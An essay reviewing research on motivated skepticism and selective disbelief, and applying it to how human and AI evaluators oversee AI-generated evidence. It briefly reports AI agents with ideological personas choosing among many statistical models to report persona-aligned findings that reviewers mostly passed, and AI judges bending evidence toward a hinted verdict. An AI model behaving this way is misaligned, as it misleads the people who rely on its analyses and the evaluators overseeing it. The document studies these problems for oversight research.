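# Motivated Skepticism Toward AI-Generated Evidence and Its Consequences for Oversight

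## What selective disbelief is and how it is measured

Selective disbelief is the tendency to rate evidence lower when it contradicts what one believes or wants to be true. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly with arguments and research reports that people wrote. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because AI systems produce much of the advice and analysis that people judge, and developers depend on evaluators, human or automated, to catch the errors in it.

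Suppose a policy adviser believes that immigration weakens public support for the welfare state and receives two reports from AI agents (programs that plan and carry out a task on their own), both based on the same international survey. One report finds that immigration lowers support for welfare. The adviser reads the summary, finds it sensible and files it. The other report finds that immigration raises support. This time the adviser reads the methods section, asks why the agent left out certain countries, questions the control variables and writes a page of objections.

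The adviser is hypothetical, but such reports are easy to obtain. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question, varying only a short paragraph that described what the agent believed. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with an anti-immigration persona tended to report that immigration had a negative effect on support for welfare, while those with a pro-immigration persona tended to report a positive effect. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Across four topics, an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of 160 reports, and pass rates did not differ significantly between reports from opposing personas.

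Miao and colleagues also asked people with PhD-level statistical training to judge 40 of the analyses, three people to each, without telling them that an AI had done the work. The average reviewer passed 69%. Roughly three in ten careful readings therefore found an error that the reader thought serious, though readers often disagreed about which analyses had one. An adviser with ordinary standards who read only unwelcome reports this carefully would reject about three in ten of them and none of the welcome ones, simply because the checking was uneven.

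### The pattern, its possible causes and general distrust of AI

Selective disbelief is the tendency to evaluate otherwise identical information more favourably when it supports one's own side, whatever the subject. This extends the definition that Ditto et al. (2019) used when they pooled experiments on political bias. It leaves the cause open, which is useful here because several explanations fit the adviser's behaviour.

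One proposed cause is motivated skepticism, in which the adviser looks harder for faults because they want the conclusion to be false. The idea draws on Kunda's (1990) distinction between accuracy goals, which lead people to use the methods of reasoning they consider most appropriate, and directional goals, which lead them to use the methods most likely to yield the conclusion they want. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, applied the idea to political argument. They hold that feelings about an issue come to mind automatically, before deliberate thought, and that people then try to be fair but often fail, mostly without noticing.

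Selective disbelief may not require a wish to disbelieve, though. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, proposed a model in which reading an argument automatically brings to mind what the reader already believes about the subject. If the argument clashes with those beliefs, the reader searches memory for material against it, and any such material lowers the reader's rating of the argument. If the argument fits, the reader makes no such search. This produces a disconfirmation bias, in which people try harder to find faults in incongruent evidence (evidence that contradicts their beliefs) than in congruent evidence (evidence that agrees with their beliefs). The model has no motivational part, but Edwards and Smith leave open whether a desire to undermine the argument might start the search.

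*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) reviews the broader tendency to seek and interpret evidence in favour of existing beliefs, and describes people doing this even for hypotheses in which they have no personal stake. The adviser may also have good grounds for the original belief, in which case a study that contradicts it is more likely than usual to contain a mistake.

General distrust of AI differs from selective disbelief because it should lower ratings of welcome and unwelcome reports alike. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that people with a low opinion of AI reasoning rate AI texts lower even when the quality is comparable. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants who thought the average person outperforms the AI departed further from its scores, but the correlation was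 weak (0.18). In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people with more trust in AI were less likely to check a chatbot's answer against other sources. None of this shows whether a person doubts unwelcome answers more than welcome ones.

An experiment can separate general distrust of AI from selective disbelief by varying both who wrote a report and which side it supports. Suppose readers give human-written reports 70 points out of 100 when they agree with the conclusion and 50 when they do not, and give AI-written reports 60 and 40. The 10 points that AI reports lose on both sides reflect distrust of AI, and the 20-point gap within each kind of author is selective disbelief. If AI reports scored 70 and 30 instead, readers would be marking reports down for being AI-written only when they disliked the conclusion. Neither general distrust nor ordinary selective disbelief alone would explain that.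 Researchers cannot distinguish these patterns if they show people only unwelcome AI reports.

### Ratings, scrutiny and belief change

Researchers measure selective disbelief by asking people how good the evidence is, recording how long or how hard they examine it, and tracking how much their beliefs change. These measures often agree but can differ.

The most direct measure is to have people rate the strength of arguments. Edwards and Smith gave 54 students short arguments, each with one premise and one conclusion, on seven contested issues. They told the students to set aside their views of the conclusion and judge only whether it followed from the premise. On five of the issues, the students still rated arguments that conflicted with their beliefs about half as strong as those that agreed with them. There was no significant difference on the other two, death sentences for minors and blood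 alcohol checks. Taber and Lodge had participants rate real interest groups' arguments about gun control and affirmative action from 0 to 100. They also asked participants to be even-handed, and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students. The gap persisted among those who knew most about politics or felt most strongly, while the least knowledgeable showed little or none. One weakness of ratings is that a low score may reflect dislike of the conclusion as much as a judgment of the argument. When Taber and Lodge asked people to list their thoughts, a fair number wrote simply that they liked or disliked what they had read.

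Scrutiny is harder to fake than a rating. Edwards and Smith found that students spent longer reading arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, on the same five issues where the ratings differed. In Taber and Lodge's experiments, the average difference was a second or two, just short of statistical significance, but it grew to four to seven seconds (a 25–50% increase) among participants with more political knowledge or stronger attitudes. Reading time alone is ambiguous, since a slow reader may be looking for flaws or taking an unfamiliar point seriously. The thoughts participants listed help distinguish these explanations. In both studies, conflicting material drew more thoughts, and most of them were attempts at refutation.

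Research on AI answers uses similar traces. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants could check a language model's answer by opening the links beside it or searching the internet, and the researchers compared this behaviour with what participants said they had relied on. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined accepting, checking and challenging in 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from real conversations. Cues such as source attribution and expressed uncertainty generally accompanied both checking and challenging, so it is risky to treat every sign of scrutiny as doubt. Chat logs also seldom record what users believed beforehand, so researchers usually cannot tell whether the challenged answers were the unwelcome ones.

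To measure belief change, Taber and Lodge asked people the same six attitude questions before and after they read a balanced set of arguments, then measured how steeply the later answers rose with the earlier ones. A slope of 1 means no change in extremity, and a slope above 1 means people on both sides became more extreme. The slope was 1.27 for the most knowledgeable third of those who read about affirmative action.

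That design had no comparison group, because everyone read the same mixture of evidence. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) randomly assigned people to different evidence in three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. Of 24 estimated effects, 23 were in the direction of the evidence, for supporters and opponents alike. Only 11 were statistically significant at the 5% level, and because the effects are averages, some individuals may have moved the other way. Still, the results give little support to the idea that contrary evidence generally strengthens people's original views.

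The measures can disagree because people can call a study poor and still shift towards its conclusion. The clearest case is in the appendix to the published article, where Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the classic 1979 death-penalty experiment and reproduced its lopsided ratings. Supporters of capital punishment rated the study in favour of deterrence 3.2 points better conducted than the study against it, and opponents rated it 2.8 points worse. Yet in the randomised comparison, seeing two studies that supported deterrence instead of two that contradicted it moved both groups about one point towards belief in deterrence on a seven-point scale.

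The right measure depends on what the judgment is for. A public fact-check is meant to change what people believe, so the measure should be how far their beliefs move. A developer who collects verdicts on model outputs sees only the rating, not the evaluator's private belief, so a biased rating can do damage even if that belief has moved towards the truth.

### How far belief should move

Bayes' rule gives the standard answer to how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. For a claim *H* and evidence *E*, its odds form is:

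$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The prior is *P(H)*, the probability a person gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and the first fraction on the right expresses it as odds. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the two fractions gives the person's odds after seeing the evidence.

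Two people can update correctly on the same report and still disagree because they started with different beliefs. Suppose the adviser gives a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that immigration raises support for welfare. Suppose also that a report like the unwelcome one would appear 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the adviser's new odds are 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. A colleague who starts at 80% and uses the same likelihood ratio goes from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%.

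Continued disagreement after people see the same evidence is therefore weak proof of selective disbelief. The likelihood ratio they assign to that evidence is more informative. If the adviser gives the unwelcome report a ratio of only 1.2, the probability rises to just 23%. That suggests selective disbelief if the adviser would have given the full 3 to an equally good report supporting the other side. The way researchers measure belief change also matters. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) separates a switch of stance from a change in the strength of a belief. The adviser's move from 20% to 43% is substantial, but a count of switches would miss it.

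Some doubt about the reports is justified on any view. Nickerson explains that an observation is weak evidence about a hypothesis when it is about equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false, so that the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Miao and colleagues ran their agents on scrambled data in which immigration had no real connection to welfare attitudes, and the opposing personas still reported opposing effects, though the gap was smaller. Anyone who knows that an agent had such a persona should therefore move the likelihood ratio towards 1, for welcome and unwelcome reports alike. It is harder to say whether a person's prior may itself lower the ratio, on the grounds that a surprising result casts doubt on its source.

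### AI-generated evidence, oversight and two kinds of error

AI-generated evidence takes several forms. One is advice, such as a second opinion on a person's symptoms. *What's the Difference?* (2026) treats such advice as outside evidence that the user must combine with an existing belief, and cites earlier work in which advice that agreed with people's first judgment raised their certainty more. Another form is argument. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued with people about their conspiracy beliefs. When participants' belief fell, they mostly credited the AI's facts and reasoning. Those who were not persuaded complained that the evidence was thin and that the AI was untrustworthy, though a complaint made afterwards may be a reason for the disbelief or an excuse for it. AI systems also produce fact-checks, and in *Show me the evidence* (2026) participants could read the source material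 next to the AI's verdict. Other forms include data analyses, like those the adviser received, and research results, including mathematical proofs.

Oversight here means that evaluators check AI outputs and behaviour, and their verdicts affect how a developer trains a model, whether the developer releases it, or whether anyone uses what it produces. A reviewer who decides whether an agent's analysis goes into a government paper is doing oversight, but a voter who argues with a chatbot is only judging AI-generated evidence. The evaluator may also be another AI system. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes AI judges that gather the right evidence for themselves and then reinterpret it to fit a verdict hinted at in their instructions.

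An evaluator can err by rejecting a true output or accepting a false one. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) uses the term undertrust for relying on a system less than its abilities justify, and overtrust for relying on it more than they justify. Research on automation uses the related terms automation neglect, for giving a machine's output less weight than its accuracy warrants, and automation bias, for accepting an output that the evaluator's own information should have led them to reject.

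Selective disbelief can lead the same person to accept false outputs and reject true ones, and an overall acceptance rate will not reveal it. For example, an evaluator might judge 100 outputs, half congruent and half incongruent, with 35 correct in each half. If the evaluator accepts all 50 congruent outputs and only 20 of the incongruent ones, the total accepted is 70, which matches the number of correct outputs. But the evaluator has accepted 15 false congruent outputs and rejected at least 15 true incongruent ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) used AI answers of which 70% were correct, so accepting about 70% would be an appropriate level of reliance, but it also measured accuracy on the wrong answers separately.

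People are least likely to notice false outputs that fit their expectations. In a survey of 192 people by Ryser and colleagues, some participants said they recognised a chatbot's fabrications by intuition or because an answer contradicted common sense. Those cues are missing when a fabrication agrees with common sense, so people probably undercount the errors they have encountered.

Researchers disagree about whether selective disbelief is a fault. Taber and Lodge, whose experiments often serve as evidence of bias, sympathize with the view that people may reasonably give heavy weight to attitudes they have formed with care. They sympathize equally with the objection that someone who bends every new fact to fit an old belief can no longer learn from evidence. Researchers also disagree about whether doubt or deference is the larger risk when people check AI. Ryser and colleagues cite a global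 survey in which 66% of employees relied on the output of language models without verifying it, which points to deference. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* describes people overruling an AI when they should have listened to it. The answer may well differ between a patient, a mathematician and a paid evaluator, and it depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

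## The view that people doubt evidence because it is unwelcome

Many psychologists think that wishes cause much selective disbelief, although it can also arise without any wish to disbelieve, as in Edwards and Smith's model of memory search. These psychologists need to explain how a wish could change someone's reasoning, since most people who reject an unwelcome study think they have judged it on its merits.

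### How a wish could affect reasoning

Critics in the 1970s pointed out that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning had another explanation. People might reach flattering conclusions simply because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. Some theorists decided that no experiment could settle the matter. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the most influential answer in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She blamed the stalemate partly on researchers' failure to explore how motives affect thinking, and proposed a mechanism.

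Kunda argues that people who want a conclusion to be true try to build a case for it that would persuade an impartial observer. They search their memory for beliefs and rules of inference that support the conclusion, and sometimes combine what they find into new beliefs. Their wish biases this search. For example, students who want to believe that they will succeed academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures, and may work out a theory of why their personality suits academic work. Every memory may be accurate, but the students don't realize that they also know things that would support the opposite conclusion, and that they would probably have thought of those instead if they had wanted a different conclusion.

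People may also apply a correct rule of inference only when it helps them reach the conclusion they want. Someone who knows that small samples are unreliable might remember this when reading an unwelcome survey and forget it when reading a welcome one.

People reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it, and Kunda notes that they often have to accept conclusions they dislike when the arguments for them are strong. Motivated skepticism should therefore be weaker when the evidence is hard to fault.

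Kunda also drew on experiments about the wish to be accurate. Philip Tetlock found that people showed less of several common biases if they were told, before they saw the information, that they would have to justify their judgments to others. Telling them afterwards had no effect. Kunda concluded that the wish to be accurate changes how people take information in.

### The death-penalty experiment

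Most later work starts from an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study tracked murder rates over time and the other compared states, and the researchers varied which method went with which result.

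The students first saw a card with only a study's result. They then read about its method and criticisms of it, and rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8. In the averages that Guess and Coppock reprint, supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 for quality and the other study −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. The ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern. Opponents were much harsher on the unwelcome study, but they rated even the welcome one slightly below the midpoint, so they do not quite fit the common description of this experiment, that the students accepted welcome evidence at face value.

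The students also reported how each study had changed their views. After seeing only the results, both groups said they had moved with the evidence. Supporters, for instance, reported moving 1.3 points towards the death penalty after the favourable result and 0.7 points away from it after the unfavourable one. Once they had read the details and criticisms, supporters reported moving towards the death penalty after *both* studies (by 0.8 and 0.7 points), and opponents reported moving away from it after both (by 0.9 and 0.8). The unwelcome study seems to have lost its influence once the students had material they could argue with, as Kunda's account would predict. These are only self-reports, though, and Guess and Coppock's randomised replication found that beliefs moved with the evidence.

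Students who supported the death penalty believed that it deters murder, and presumably also wanted this to be true. Either the belief or the wish could have lowered their rating of the contrary study, so the rating alone does not establish a motive. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change what people want while leaving their beliefs about the subject largely unchanged.

### Experiments that vary the wish

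Kunda tested this view in a study that Edwards and Smith describe. Participants read an argument linking caffeine to fibrocystic disease, which they were told occurs only in women. Few of them would have known much about the subject, so men and women probably started with similar beliefs. The women still judged the argument weaker than the men did.

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied how much information people want before they accept a conclusion. In one experiment, participants judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. They kept looking for something nice to say when they liked him, but when they disliked him they "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day", according to a summary quoted by Decision Science News, a blog about decision research. In another experiment the blog describes, participants put saliva on a test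 strip to find out whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Those who got the bad result took longer to accept it and were more likely to repeat the test. According to Edwards and Smith, they were also more likely to question the test's accuracy.

A wish to reject a claim can even improve someone's logic. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) used a well-known puzzle in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right cards are E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Typically, about 20% of people get this right. Many overlook the 7 and choose the 4, which cannot disprove the rule.

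Dawson and colleagues rewrote the puzzle so that some people would want the rule to be false. They used a questionnaire to class 44 students as high or low in "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. Some students then tested the claim that everyone high in lability in a sample of monks and rabbis had died early, and others tested the claim that everyone low in lability had. When the claim implied an early death for people like themselves, 46% of students picked the right two cards, compared with 10% when it did not.

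In a second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes such as "All women are bad drivers". Of those testing a negative stereotype about their own group, 52% solved the puzzle, compared with 16% of everyone else. Familiarity with one's own group does not explain the difference, because only 14% of those testing a *positive* stereotype about their own group solved it. Prior belief might explain some of it, since people often have good reason to think an insult to their group is false. Prior belief explains the first experiment less convincingly, because few students can have had firm views about emotions and the lifespan of monks.

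These results suggest that motivated skepticism is not always bad reasoning. About half of the threatened students tested the claim properly, compared with fewer than one in five of the others. Someone checking evidence may therefore be more likely to miss errors in reports they are happy to believe.

Researchers can also make an unwelcome conclusion less threatening. *When Beliefs Yield* tested this with self-affirmation, in which people reflect on something they value about themselves. The researchers concluded that biased evaluation and resistance to persuasion come partly from a wish to protect one's identity. This is useful evidence about motive because reflecting on one's own values should not change how plausible an unrelated claim is.

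### From first reaction to verdict

These experiments and theories suggest that readers react first to the conclusion. Taber and Lodge describe this reaction as an automatic feeling, such as liking or disliking Hillary Clinton, while Edwards and Smith describe it as a clash with what the reader already believes.

Edwards and Smith's second experiment gives the emotional version some support. They recruited 85 students with middling scores on a test of facts about the death penalty, which kept differences in knowledge small, and asked them to rate an argument against the death penalty. Supporters of the death penalty rated the argument lower than opponents did, and supporters with strong feelings rated it lowest. The gap between the two sides was wider among students with strong feelings, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

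After the initial reaction, the reader either looks for faults or moves on. Welcome evidence is accepted more easily because a reader who never looks for its faults will not find them. In Edwards and Smith's first experiment, the two issues that produced no bias were the ones the students knew least about and were among those they felt least strongly about. The students may not have cared enough to look for objections, or they may not have been able to think of any.

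If the reader does look, the search tends to be one-sided. When students in Edwards and Smith's study listed their thoughts about a conclusion they disagreed with, they typically produced at least twice as many points against it as for it, and on two issues more than three times as many. Some listed the same objection twice in different words. People also favour sources that share their views when they can choose what to read. Taber and Lodge showed students a board of 16 hidden arguments, labelled by source, and asked them to choose eight even-handedly. The most politically knowledgeable students took 70–75% of their arguments from groups on their own side.

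Edwards and Smith thought their findings counted against Kunda's account. They read Kunda as saying that people search for support for their own position whether or not an argument agrees with it. On that reading, people should take as long to judge a welcome argument as an unwelcome one, and have as many thoughts about it. But Kunda explicitly allows that a wish may make reasoning longer or shorter depending on the circumstances. Both accounts involve a biased search of memory, and they differ mainly over what starts the search and whether people search harder when they disagree with an argument.

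Finally, the reader has to decide when to stop examining the evidence. Dawson and colleagues say that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like, and some supporting evidence is usually enough. They ask "Must I believe this?" about a claim they dislike, and almost any study has some weakness in its sample, method or analysis that lets them answer no. However, Dawson and colleagues report that people who would rather reject a claim generally accept it if the evidence is solid and they examine it carefully.

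Choosing when to stop gathering evidence can bias a person's conclusion even if they read every piece of evidence correctly. Suppose a medical test is wrong 5% of the time, for people with and without a deficiency, and that errors on repeated tests are independent. Someone accepts a good result immediately, but repeats the test after a bad one and believes the second result. If they have the deficiency, their chance of missing it rises from 5% to 9.75%. If they are healthy, their chance of a false alarm falls from 5% to 0.25%. Repeating the test is reasonable, but doing so only after a bad result creates the bias.

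### Whether knowledge and ability make it worse

Taber and Lodge predicted that knowledgeable people would be more prone to motivated skepticism. They argued that it requires both a motive, which strong feelings provide, and an ability to find objections, which knowledge provides. Their two experiments involved 126 and 136 students, who each rated eight arguments and took a 17-question test of political knowledge.

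The table shows how closely students' ratings followed their prior attitudes. A value of 0 means attitudes made no difference, while 1 means that going from the most opposed attitude to the most supportive would shift ratings across the entire scale, from favouring one side's arguments to favouring the other's.

| Experiment and issue | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third |
|---|---|---|
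| First, affirmative action | −0.23 (not significant) | 0.67 |
| First, gun control | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Second, affirmative action | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.51 |
| Second, gun control | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.48 |

Three of the four comparisons fit the prediction. The exception was gun control in the first experiment, where the least knowledgeable students were about as biased as the most knowledgeable. Each figure comes from only 17 to 24 students, so the results are a reason to take the idea seriously but do not settle it.

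Dan Kahan and colleagues made a similar argument about reasoning ability. In a 2017 study, they asked Americans to interpret a small table of numbers, presented as either results for a skin cream or data on gun control. People who were better with numbers did better on the skin-cream version. On the gun-control version, they were more divided along political lines than people who were worse with numbers. Kahan argues that skilled reasoners use their skill to defend the position of their own group.

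*Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger study, gives a more mixed picture. It cites Kahan's findings but also cites a later replication attempt as a reason for caution. In 2023, the researchers gave 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the UK a 16-question news quiz, mostly about immigration, climate change, inequality and science. They used separate opinion questions to work out which answers each person would welcome. For example, one UK question asked whether Muslims make up more than 20% of the population. The correct answer is no, which is the less welcome answer for someone who opposes immigration.

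Participants got 40.5% of questions right when the correct answer was unwelcome, and about 18 percentage points more when it was welcome. On questions with unwelcome answers, each extra point on a 12-item reasoning test raised the score by 1.1 percentage points, and each step up a five-step education scale raised it by 1.6. Reasoning ability and education helped about as much on questions with welcome answers, so they did little to close the gap.

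The average combines topics with different results. Each step of education widened the gap by 4.1 points on science, a category that included public health and some conspiracy theories, but narrowed it by 4.5 points on immigration. Cefala and colleagues found that people with more ability also tended to have stronger opinions on the science topics, and suggest that those opinions may be a larger part of their identity. If so, the gap depends on how invested a person is in a particular question, and people with more ability will be more invested in some questions but not others.

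Participants then took the quiz again, this time with a report on each question. They knew that each report had a 75% chance of being right. When a report contradicted their first answer, they changed that answer only 31% of the time, even though the report would have been right in about three-quarters of these disagreements. They were 3.6 percentage points less likely to change it if the report was unwelcome. So selective disbelief affected how they used new information, but its effect was small compared with their general reluctance to change an answer.

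Cefala and colleagues call the 18-point gap motivated reasoning, but their model allows it to come both from people's wishes and from people simply finding welcome claims more likely to be true. They take no position on how much each contributes. The difficulty of the questions may also affect the gap. Cefala and colleagues note that a study by Angelucci and Prat, which used a much easier quiz, found a gap of only about 2 points. This fits Kunda's view that people need some room to justify the answer they want, since an easy question leaves them very little.

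### The size of the effect and political differences

Much of the evidence for motivated skepticism comes from small groups of students. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments on American politics with more than 18,000 participants. In each, people judged information that was closely matched except for which side it favoured. In one, Democrats and Republicans both viewed a welfare policy more favourably when told that their own party supported it. Ditto and colleagues left out Taber and Lodge's experiments because the arguments for the two sides differed too much in content.

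The average correlation between how welcome the information was and how favourably people judged it was 0.245, equivalent to a difference of roughly half a standard deviation if the groups are of equal size. A typical person judging welcome information would rate it higher than about 69% of people would rate matching information that was unwelcome to them. This moderate effect is large enough to matter when many people make many judgments, but far too small to predict what any one person will say.

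The effect was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255), although older research had led some psychologists to expect more bias among conservatives. When Ditto and colleagues surveyed 951 visitors to a website, Democrats thought the average Republican was much more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans thought the reverse.

Baron and Jost (2019) argue in *False Equivalence* that the meta-analysis does not show that the two sides are equally biased. They object, among other things, that the selection of studies made a finding of equal bias likely. Ditto and colleagues reply in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that the studies covered a wide range of issues central to American politics.

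Baron and Jost also object that the experiments may have measured sensible Bayesian updating instead of bias. This objection is harder to answer, because liberals and conservatives differ in what they believe as well as what they want. Ditto and colleagues had acknowledged in the original article that explanations based on prior expectations are "notoriously difficult to rule out completely". They tried to make such explanations less plausible by matching the information closely and including only studies that asked people to judge the information itself.

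## The view that doubting surprising evidence is mostly reasonable

Baron and Jost object that apparent bias may be sensible Bayesian updating. A claim that contradicts well-supported beliefs is evidence that its source has made a mistake, so a person can reasonably think less of a study because of what it found. For example, someone whose bathroom scale shows a gain of ten kilograms overnight will suspect the scale. They would also suspect it if it showed a loss of ten kilograms, even if they wanted to lose weight.

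### How a surprising claim counts against its source

A simple model shows how much doubt this reasoning justifies. Suppose a source has an 80% chance of being reliable. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one picks at random between "yes" and "no". A reader who thinks "yes" is 10% likely then hears the source report "yes".

If the true answer is yes, the chance of this report is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, because the source is either reliable or happens to be right. If the true answer is no, the source must be unreliable and happen to be wrong, so the chance is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9, which turns the reader's odds of 1 to 9 into even odds, or a 50% probability of "yes".

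The reader should also revise their trust in the source. Before the report, the chance of hearing "yes" from a reliable source was 8% (0.8 × 0.1), and the chance of hearing it from an unreliable one was 10% (0.2 × 0.5). After the reader hears "yes", the probability that the source is reliable is 8/18, or 44%, down from 80%. The same report raises the reader's belief in the claim from 10% to 50%.

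In general, if *p* is the reader's prior and *r* is the probability that the source is reliable, then:

$$\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{1+r}{1-r}\qquad\qquad \text{new reliability}=\frac{2rp}{1-r+2rp}$$

The table applies these formulas to four readers who hear the same report and all start with 80% trust in the source.

| Belief in the claim before | Belief in the claim after | Trust in the source after |
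|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 7% |
| 10% | 50% | 44% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 88% |

A reader can therefore rate a source harshly and still update a lot on its evidence. The reader who started at 10% moves 40 points towards the claim and thinks the source is probably unreliable, while the reader who started at 90% moves only 9 points and thinks better of the source than before. An experimenter who asked only about the quality of the source would see a large gap between their ratings and might call it bias, although both readers followed Bayes' rule exactly.

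The prior does not appear in the formula for the likelihood ratio, so all four readers give the report the same weight, a ratio of 9. Their priors change only what they conclude about the source. In this model, then, a surprising claim can justify thinking less of its source, but not giving the report less weight.

The model can also justify checking surprising reports more closely. After the report, the reader who started at 10% thinks there is a 50% chance that the claim is false, while the reader who started at 90% puts the chance at about 1%. The first reader therefore has much more to gain from spending time on checking. This defence depends on the prior being well founded, since a reader who is confidently wrong will spend that time looking for mistakes in true reports.

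### Ratings and beliefs when researchers randomise the evidence

Guess and Coppock repeated the 1979 death-penalty experiment and found this combination of harsh ratings and real updating. The *Errata* to the published article correct the number of participants from 683 to 686. Of these participants, 118 read one study on each side, as the original students had.

These 118 people rated the studies as lopsidedly as the original students had. After reading both studies in full, supporters said they had become 2.6 points more favourable to the death penalty, on a scale from −8 to 8, and opponents said they had become 3.1 points less favourable. Guess and Coppock reproduced both original findings, but they argue that the original researchers drew the wrong conclusion because everyone in 1979 read the same mixture of evidence, leaving no comparison group.

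For comparison, Guess and Coppock randomly assigned the other participants in the new experiment to read two studies that found deterrence, two that found the opposite, or a pair that included at least one inconclusive study. Each study that found deterrence raised opponents' belief in deterrence by about 0.31 points on a seven-point scale, and each study against it lowered supporters' belief by about 0.36. A study that favored the participants' own side had a smaller estimated effect, at 0.12 points for supporters, which was not statistically significant, and 0.20 for opponents.

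Both groups seem to have changed their views more in response to the studies they had most reason to dislike. The source model predicts this, because surprising reports leave more room for updating. The pattern could also come from the scale, since someone who already chooses 6 out of 7 can move up by at most one point.

People's support for the death penalty changed less than their belief about its effects. According to the corrected figures in the *Errata*, reading two studies for deterrence instead of two against it raised support by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. Nearly all of the change among supporters came from the studies against deterrence. The estimates for opponents were too small to distinguish from zero, as we would expect if they opposed executions mostly for reasons other than deterrence.

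Guess and Coppock also checked whether any group, such as people with extreme views or strong party loyalties, moved away from the evidence. They found one possible case, people who said gun control mattered little to them, but it disappeared once they allowed for the number of tests they had run. In the experiments on the minimum wage and the death penalty, the effects were somewhat weaker but still present at least ten days later.

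The backfire effect, the idea that corrections strengthen false beliefs, became popular after Nyhan and Reifler (2010) reported it for corrections about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for it on a much larger scale. In an early version of their work, which Guess and Coppock cite, they found it in one of 36 tests. In the published article, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), they tested 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no correction that reliably made people more wrong.

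Backfire may still happen in particular cases. Guess and Coppock mention an experiment in which correcting a vaccine myth made people who already distrusted vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and a later study reproduced the result. They also concede that people may react differently when arguing with an opponent than when reading a dry summary of research.

Research outside the laboratory also suggests that strong evidence can change loyal partisans' views. In *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, Onishi (2026) studied the "Partygate" scandal over gatherings at the British prime minister's office during the pandemic. A video about the scandal came out unexpectedly during a national survey, so Onishi could compare people who answered before and after it. Even among supporters of the governing party, those who answered afterwards rated the government lower. Onishi argues that partisans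 are less able to engage in motivated reasoning when the evidence of serious misconduct is clear and it is obvious who was responsible.

These results rule out the strongest version of motivated skepticism, in which people reject unwelcome evidence or treat it as support for their own side. They don't rule out a weaker version, in which people change their beliefs in the right direction but not as much as they should. To test for that, researchers need to know how much someone with no preferred conclusion would have changed their beliefs.

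### Why a wish and a prior are hard to tell apart

Motive and surprise are hard to separate even in the medical experiments, where the wish for a good result seems obvious. In a 2003 study of reactions to medical results by Ditto and colleagues, the bad results were less expected than the good ones, as well as less welcome. People who doubt a bad result may be frightened, or they may be surprised because they feel well and know that most people do not have the disease.

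Suppose 5% of people have an enzyme deficiency and a test for it is wrong 5% of the time. Someone who gets a bad result has only a 50% chance of having the deficiency, while someone who gets a good result has a 99.7% chance of being healthy. A person who didn't care which result they got would repeat the test after a bad result but not after a good one.

This affects how we should judge the lopsided retesting described in the previous section. With a single test, about 50 people in 1,000 would get a wrong answer. If everyone with a bad result took the test again and believed the second result, about seven would. But this policy also roughly doubles the number of missed deficiencies, from 2.5 to about 5 per 1,000. Whether it is a good policy depends on how much worse a missed deficiency is than a false alarm. An observer cannot infer from the retesting alone that wishful thinking caused it.

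Political experiments have the same problem. In a typical study, researchers randomly give people information that favours one party or the other and compare the reactions of Democrats and Republicans. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand explain why such designs often cannot show that a motive caused a difference in their reactions. Random assignment determines only what people read, so the difference could come from what they want or from what they already believe, as in the 1979 experiment.

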